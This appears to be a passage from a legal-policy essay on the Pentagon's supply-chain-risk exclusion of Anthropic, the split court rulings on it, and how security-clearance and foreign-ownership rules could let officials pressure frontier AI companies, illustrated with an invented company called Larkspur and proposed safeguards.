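Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought "financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than letting the military choose how to obtain AI while the United States was at war with Iran. They also said Anthropic had not shown that its speech had been chilled during the case,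 according to MeriTalk. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

The department upheld its decision on reconsideration in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, who is also on the panel hearing Zaid's case and the law firm appeals. Trump appointed both judges. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

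Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it might train a future one to refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. That would "deny" the department a function, whatever Anthropic's motive. The risk remained even without a kill switch, because the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", as he put it, and would eventually need newer models.

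The text gives this reading some support. The earlier law refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while Congress used the broader words "any person" and "manipulate" eight years later. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

Henderson objected that "manipulate" appears at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which she thought showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.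 The concern is realistic because software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products, and Katsas's definition contains no clear exception for a company that does so openly.

The majority held that any error in notice was harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's reply and rejected it on June 3. The majority also accepted that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although a user may need time to replace even a product it distrusts.

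The two courts disagreed most directly about motive. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. But Lin had focused on the company's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. Michael's memo mentions that criticism repeatedly, so her finding could be right even if the department was not hostile to Anthropic's views on regulation.

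On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20.

| Measure | What it did | Position on November 20, 2026 |
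|---|---|---|
| Trump's direction to agencies | Ended all federal use of Claude | Lin ruled that the agencies could not carry it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Banned all their business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 determination | Excludes Claude from the department's systems and contractors' work on them | In force, with Anthropic's request for rehearing pending |

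Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for their other business. The department can keep removing it from military systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's August ruling had made little practical difference to those systems. Within days of the ruling, Michael posted that the label still applied to the department and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

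### Where refusing to buy becomes punishment

The government's best argument is that a military needs to know before an operation that its tools will do whatever the law allows. This holds even if Anthropic is loyal. "Lethal autonomous warfare" has no precise boundary, and a system that picks targets for a human to approve in three seconds might fall on either side. On this argument, a commander who disagrees with a supplier in the middle of a war should not have to negotiate.

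Two incidents made the worry more concrete. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Then, after the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company took no action to stop it. An official could still reasonably prefer a supplier that does not ask about its product's role in military operations.

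No one disputed that the department could stop buying from Anthropic for these reasons. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. If Hegseth had accepted the offer, Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million in defence work and had little to sue over.

The strongest reason for a formal exclusion is that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other companies sell to the department. If a contractor builds Claude into a battlefield planning system, the department depends on Anthropic's choices even if it doesn't deal with the company directly. The department could have asked each contractor where it used Claude and dealt with the risky cases individually. Katsas thought Hegseth could reasonably avoid the delay and expense of that inquiry by making a "clean break".

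The argument applies only where the department depends on Claude. The department does not depend on it when a contractor uses it to answer airline customers, or when a mortgage regulator uses it. Measures that reach those uses do not make military systems more reliable. They make it more expensive for Anthropic to refuse the department's terms, by taking away customers who were content with its restrictions. A supplier that rejects a buyer's terms normally loses only that sale, but Hegseth threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers as well.

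The department also could have removed Claude from its systems without publicly accusing Anthropic of betraying the country. Lin concluded that the posts were meant to make an example of the company. The obvious audience was other AI developers negotiating with the Pentagon.

The Section 4713 exclusion is harder to classify. Its scope fits the department's security argument reasonably well, but Hegseth had threatened a designation as the penalty for refusing to sign. If the restrictions themselves were the risk, signing would have removed it, and the deadline was a chance to solve the problem. But the government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", a risk that signing would not have removed. That fear is hard to reconcile with the government's win in Washington, which it owed to the majority tracing the exclusion to Anthropic's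 refusal to sign. The refusal may have convinced officials that Anthropic's promises were worthless, but then the decision rested on their opinion of the company, which they had formed partly from its public statements.

A future defence secretary could get much of the same result with less legal risk. The secretary could let an AI company's contract expire, require "all lawful uses" in every new contract and tell contractors which models they may build into military products, without calling the company a threat or mentioning its other customers. The company could still allege retaliation, but *Umbehr* left open whether bidders for new contracts can bring that claim, and a uniform contract term would be poor evidence that the government had singled the company out.

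## How clearance rules would reach a frontier AI company

The Defense Department excluded Anthropic's products under procurement law. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which gives the government a different kind of leverage over a company. The rules for these clearances, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, determine who may run a contractor as well as who may read its classified files.

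### Getting and keeping a facility clearance

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance, and the work must require access to classified information. A company cannot apply on its own. It must be organised and located in the United States, have a record of honest and lawful business, and employ enough cleared people to follow the rules. The responsible security agency, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, must also judge that the company does not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". The section does not define unacceptable risk.

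The security agency can take a clearance away by three routes:

- **Termination.** The agency can end the clearance administratively once the company no longer needs access to classified information. An official who cancels all of a company's classified contracts therefore also removes the reason for its clearance, without having to find any fault. The company then needs a new sponsor to get back in.
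- **Invalidation.** The company cannot bid for or win new classified work, and can continue its existing work only if the customer agency agrees. The section sets no time limit.
- **Revocation.** The agency can revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect classified information, or that cannot comply with the security rules. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

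The section gives the company no hearing in any of these situations. The government would very likely argue that *Egan* bars judges from reviewing these decisions too, although that case concerned one man's clearance.

### Which executives and directors need a clearance

eCFR's *Procedures* requires every cleared company to fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the facility. The senior management official is accountable for running the facility and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer supervises the protection of classified information, and another official runs the programme for detecting insider threats. One employee can hold more than one post.

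The company must also list its other key management personnel, meaning anyone who owns a majority of it or has direct or indirect authority over its management or its classified contracts. The security agency either requires each of them to hold a clearance or allows the board to formally exclude them from classified matters.

A company can easily exclude a director who attends four meetings a year, but excluding the chief executive of an AI company may be harder. The board has to declare that the excluded person will have no access to classified information and holds no position that would let them "adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally argued with the Pentagon over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who thought such limits harmed military work could reject the board's declaration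 and insist that the chief executive hold a clearance.

A laboratory can reduce this problem by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with its own managers and board. The security agency considers the two companies separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. But the parent would still train the models and write the rules for their use, so the agency could reasonably conclude that the parent's leaders influence the contract.

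### What happens when an executive loses a clearance

If the security agency suspends or revokes the facility security officer's clearance, the company must appoint another cleared employee to the post, because the rules never allow a company to exclude its security officer from classified access, even temporarily.

The senior management official has slightly more protection. The board can exclude this person temporarily while the government decides whether to grant a clearance, as long as a cleared employee takes over the security duties. The rule fits a newly hired chief executive awaiting approval. It is less clear whether it covers a chief executive whose clearance has been suspended, and the security agency would probably decide.

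The rules are most explicit about temporary clearances, which the agency can grant for up to a year while it finishes an investigation. If the agency withdraws a temporary clearance from an executive whose post requires one, the company must remove the executive from that post or lose its own temporary facility clearance. The executive cannot appeal. An AI company that is new to classified work and wants to start quickly is most likely to depend on temporary clearances.

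Requiring a company's senior management official to hold a clearance gives government officials power over who gets the job, though no rule describes it that way. Suppose a laboratory's president holds that role, and officials revoke her clearance after she says publicly that a military programme is using the laboratory's models unsafely. The board can keep her in the post and give up classified work, or it can replace her. If it chooses a deputy who shares her views, officials can refuse the deputy a clearance too. They cannot name her successor, but they can keep rejecting candidates until the board finds one they like, much as the Senate can reject a president's nominees.

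SentinelOne could legally have kept Chris Krebs, but if an officer who is required to hold a clearance loses it, the company cannot keep that officer and stay in classified work.

These rules have a sound security rationale. A chief executive can order employees to hand over files and can dismiss a security officer who objects, so a foreign government with leverage over that executive could obtain secrets it could not otherwise steal. But the veto covers only posts that require a clearance, and a company that earns little from classified work can afford to give that work up.

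### The government's say over directors

The government has a more direct say over the boards of companies with foreign investors. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest could direct its decisions in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work. The foreign interest doesn't have to have used that power. Section 117.11 sets out the main arrangements for companies with foreign owners:

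| Arrangement | Foreign investor's position | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat | The board certifies each year that the investor has no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen must serve as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | The investor keeps a voice on the board but cannot have a majority |
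| Voting trust or proxy agreement | Owns shares but gives up the votes | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the shares and join the board |

Outside directors, trustees and proxy holders must live in the United States, have no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner, and hold a clearance at the facility's level. The security agency can also consider other factors, such as how many boards a candidate already sits on. Unless the company is under a simple board resolution, these outside members and the board's cleared executives form a permanent security committee. Management needs the committee chair's agreement to replace the facility security officer. The chair also sends the agency an annual report that includes any changes in key managers or directors and the reasons for them.

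A company may hesitate to remove an outside director it doesn't want once the government has accepted that person. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn companies that a problematic director may complain to the government about improper control. Officials, however, can remove a director the company wants to keep by revoking that person's clearance.

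Frontier AI companies have raised a lot of money abroad, including from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which invested in Anthropic in 2025. A small stake without a board seat would normally require only a resolution. But the agency can also act on foreign influence unrelated to shares. It can, for instance, ask a company to change its loans or reduce its foreign income, which is substantial for a laboratory with customers around the world. The agency decides whether the influence would make a clearance "inconsistent with the national interest." Federal judges distrusted almost the same words in the law firm orders, but here they are part of a general regulation that predates any dispute with a particular company.

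### Existing ties and proposals

These rules currently apply only to the part of an AI company that does classified work, but that part is growing. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The government also tests models before their release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). It lets officials examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, though companies can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive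 order*, 2026).

In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the administration's confidential framework for these tests (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how much the tests depend on clearances. If government testers find that a model helps someone build a weapon and classify the details, the company can fix the problem properly only if some of its engineers are cleared to read them.

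On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

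Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

An auditor needs a clearance to examine a version of a model on the Pentagon's classified network, but not to examine a commercial model. If binding rules required every AI auditor to hold a clearance, officials could end an auditor's work across the industry by revoking that clearance. An auditor who thought a model was unsafe would then have a reason to keep quiet if the model was popular with the military, and a company would have a reason to hire auditors who got on well with the government.

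Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that laboratories would need to vet and clear their staff to keep foreign spies away from the most advanced models. Under current rules, a contractor must request as few clearances as its classified work requires and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". Non-citizens, who do much of the research at American laboratories, can get limited access to classified information only in rare cases, and never to Top Secret information. Clearing a whole laboratory would therefore require new rules and probably force some of its researchers out.

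| Tie to the government | Status in early December 2026 | Who needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Classified contracts | Binding rules in force | Staff who handle secrets, and key managers unless excluded |
| Foreign-ownership arrangements | Binding rules in force for cleared companies | Trustees, proxy holders and outside directors |
| Testing before release | In force but voluntary | Anyone who has to read classified results |
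| The accord's auditors and board reviews | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Only people who need classified information |
| A binding version of the accord | Under consideration | Not settled |
| Clearances for all leading researchers | Proposal | Potentially most of a laboratory's technical staff |
| Clearances for all AI auditors or safety directors | A possible extension, not a current rule | Every holder of those posts |

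### An invented laboratory

Larkspur is an invented AI company with 5,000 employees, 150 of whom hold clearances. It earns $10 billion a year. Federal agencies pay it $400 million directly, including $240 million for classified work. Companies with federal contracts pay it another $3 billion for ordinary commercial uses, such as writing software and answering customers' emails. The remaining $6.6 billion comes from customers with no federal contracts.

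| Measure | Revenue exposed | Share of total revenue | Possible loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of all 150 clearances | $240 million | 2.4% | $120 million if it lasts six months |
| Ban on direct federal contracts | $400 million | 4% | $400 million |
| Disclosure clause for federal contractors | $3 billion | 30% | $300 million if a tenth of that business leaves; $1.5 billion if half does |

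The contract ban already covers the classified work, so adding the first two losses would count that work twice. If Larkspur faced all three measures and lost a fifth of its business with contractors, it would lose $1 billion ($400 million plus $600 million), a tenth of its revenue.

The disclosure clause could do the most damage even if most customers ignored it. It would cost Larkspur as much as a year-long clearance suspension if 8 percent of the contractors' business left, and as much as the contract ban if about 13 percent did. The 30 percent share assumed for federal contractors is plausible for a company that sells mainly to large businesses, since their share was higher at both Jenner and WilmerHale. The number of customers who would leave is harder to estimate. Anthropic's estimates are a poor guide because they concerned a full ban, which is harsher than a duty to disclose.

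Officials could also disrupt much of the classified work without suspending all 150 people. Larkspur could replace its two security officers with other cleared staff, but replacing its senior management official would be harder. While the board decided what to do, the security agency could invalidate the facility clearance and stop Larkspur from bidding for new classified contracts.

Other businesses would be vulnerable in different ways. A hypothetical defence start-up that earns $160 million of its $200 million annual revenue from classified work would lose 80 percent of its revenue in a year-long suspension. It might have no commercial customers who would leave because of a disclosure clause.

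The government's power to suspend clearances now puts 2.4 percent of Larkspur's revenue at risk. If the government required clearances for everyone who works on Larkspur's most advanced models, say 1,500 researchers, that power would put nearly all of its revenue at risk. Suspending those clearances would stop Larkspur from developing new models, and within a year or two its customers would have better products to buy elsewhere.

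### Safeguards and what they would cost

Agencies sometimes need to cut off access within minutes. If an engineer is copying classified files for a foreign government, the agency should not have to hold a hearing first, and telling the engineer what investigators know could expose an informant. A useful safeguard has to allow for such cases while still making it harder to punish a critic.

Executive Order 12968 does not require reasons for a suspension, but Congress or a president could make an official sign a written finding about each suspended person within, say, 10 days. This would be a small burden, and sensitive details could go in a classified annex. The requirement would have exposed the lack of individual assessments in the law firm cases. It would do less to stop a careful official, since almost any large laboratory has somebody with foreign relatives or an unpaid debt to cite.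 But the official would have to choose a reason early and sign it, and a judge or inspector could later compare that reason with how the agency had treated similar cases elsewhere.

A ban on suspending people's clearances because of who employs them would also have few drawbacks. If a whole company becomes unsafe, for example because hackers have taken over its network, the security agency can already invalidate its facility clearance. That step addresses the company's ability to protect secrets without marking every employee as suspect. The ban would need matching limits on invalidation, or officials could use the facility clearance to get the same result as a firm-wide suspension. They could also get around the ban by listing employees one at a time, so it would work best alongside a requirement for individual findings.

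Time limits are more difficult. Procurement suspensions have an 18-month limit, but clearance suspensions have no equivalent limit. With a 60-day limit, a suspended employee would know by when to expect a decision. But some foreign intelligence investigations take much longer, and no agency will agree to restore a suspected spy's access just because a deadline has passed.

One solution would be to limit how an employee's suspension affects the employer. After 60 days, the employee would still have no access to classified information, but the government could not hold the suspension against the company's facility clearance as long as the employee stayed away from classified work. The existing rule on temporary exclusion offers a model. This would weaken the government's veto over executives without exposing classified information, though it would not help an engineer whose whole job is classified.

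Judges could examine the motive for a suspension after it took effect, so review would not slow the response to an emergency. They could read the classified evidence privately, and courts already handle secrets in criminal and surveillance cases. A judge who found retaliation could avoid deciding who deserves a clearance by sending the case back to officials who had no part in the first decision. The main obstacle is *Egan*, and Mark Zaid's appeal may settle how far that ruling reaches. If the Constitution itself bars review, Congress cannot authorize it by statute.

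Protecting a company's customers would barely reduce the government's speed or secrecy. An agency may need to know quickly whether Larkspur's model is inside a missile-warning system, but it has no comparable need to know whether the system's manufacturer uses Larkspur to draft job advertisements. A law could let agencies ask about products built into government systems and forbid them to ask about, or penalise, unrelated business.

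Congress has done something similar before. A 2012 law barred defence agencies from requiring contractors to submit political information, after proposals to make contractors disclose their political spending (Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*). In the Larkspur example, this safeguard would protect $3 billion in revenue, far more than any improvement in clearance procedure could. It would not stop customers from leaving on their own because of the president's posts.

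### An independent appeal body after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Under Executive Order 12968, the agency head appoints the panel that hears the final appeal, which gives little reassurance to someone the president has attacked by name. A panel independent of the agency would seem an obvious improvement. Secrecy and speed are not serious objections, because cleared members could work in secret and hear urgent cases within days.

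A board that hears clearance appeals would be hard to keep independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The Court counted deciding cases inside an agency as an executive power, and a clearance appeals board would exercise that power, so a president could dismiss a member who voted to restore a critic's clearance.

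On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. That reasoning would hardly extend to a clearance board, because the modern clearance system is less than a century old and has always belonged to the executive branch.

Congress could still write rules for how a board decides. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. For clearances, a law might make a revocation final only if four of five members approve it. A president could dismiss the members who objected, but would have to do so publicly. Requiring a minimum number of members could backfire, because a president could empty the board and prevent it from hearing appeals. People with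 suspended clearances would then wait indefinitely unless the law provided another way to resolve their cases.

A court would offer firmer protection. The Supreme Court left open whether a president can freely remove judges of specialised courts such as the Court of Federal Claims, which already hears disputes over government contracts. The three dissenters doubted that the majority's reasoning could exempt those courts. Congress could avoid that uncertainty by using ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, uses such judges and can act fast. Using them would solve the removal problem but conflict with *Egan*, because a judge would be reviewing a clearance decision.

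Congress could also give the job to one of its own offices, just as the Government Accountability Office reviews complaints about contract awards. The office could investigate and publish a recommendation, but it could not order an agency to restore a clearance. That would be weaker than an appeal, though a public finding of retaliation could help an AI company keep its customers and directors.

### Why a rule for every contractor is harder to challenge

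All these safeguards depend on someone being able to identify the target. A president can make that much harder by imposing the same condition on every contractor and waiting for the company he dislikes to break it.

On March 26, 2026, Trump signed an order of this kind that bars federal contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities", meaning discrimination in diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and makes them certify that they comply. A contractor that breaks the rule can lose its contracts and face an investigation under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. University staff, diversity officers and minority contractors sued, arguing that the order would deter lawful speech about race.

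On October 14, Judge Adam Abelson, a Biden appointee in Maryland, refused to block the order. He held that it prohibited only discrimination that federal law already bans, according to *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026). The order also covered only a contractor's work under the contract containing the clause. Abelson therefore found that the challengers had not shown it would reach a substantially disproportionate amount of protected speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*.

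Abelson had blocked parts of earlier diversity orders in 2025, but an appeals court reversed him in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*, 2026). The plaintiffs in both cases had challenged the orders as written, before an agency had used them against anyone. Plaintiffs who do that must show that a rule is unlawful in general. Perkins Coie only had to show what Trump had done to it, and he had put his reasons in writing. A rule that covers thousands of companies doesn't single any of them out, and it gives a judge little evidence of motive.

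Courts sometimes block general conditions. In October 2025 an Illinois judge refused to lift his block on a Labor Department certification about diversity programmes (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinforces Nationwide Block on Trump Anti-DEI Mandates* (2025)). In June 2026 a court in Washington State blocked conditions on grants to a group of local governments (HR Law Watch's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration’s DEI Executive Orders* (2026)). A group of states has also brought a separate suit against the March order (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Maryland v. Hegseth*).

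The Maryland plaintiffs dropped their case on October 28, partly because the government had conceded that using the order to retaliate against protected speech on public issues would conflict with the First Amendment. A contractor can cite that concession only after an agency singles it out, and it must then prove that the agency's motive was retaliation.

A similar rule for AI could require every company that sells advanced models to the government to have a cleared director in charge of safety. The rule would have a sensible purpose, since a director who cannot read classified test results cannot oversee the response to them. It would also apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so none of them could claim to be singled out. If officials later revoked one director's clearance, *Lee v. Garland* might keep that decision out of court. The government could thus remove a director from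 a particular company by combining a general rule with an individual clearance decision, and it could defend each separately.

The company's best chance would be to challenge the rule before the government applied it. Abelson upheld the March order because it banned conduct that was already illegal and covered only work under the contract. A rule about who sits on a company's board would differ on both points, since having an uncleared safety director is legal and the director would oversee products for every customer. The company could also argue that the president had no authority to make the rule. Presidents usually base orders to contractors on a 1949 law about buying goods and services efficiently, and several appeals courts found that it did not authorise President Biden to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated. The company would not have to prove motive to make this argument,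 but Congress could defeat it by enacting the requirement itself.
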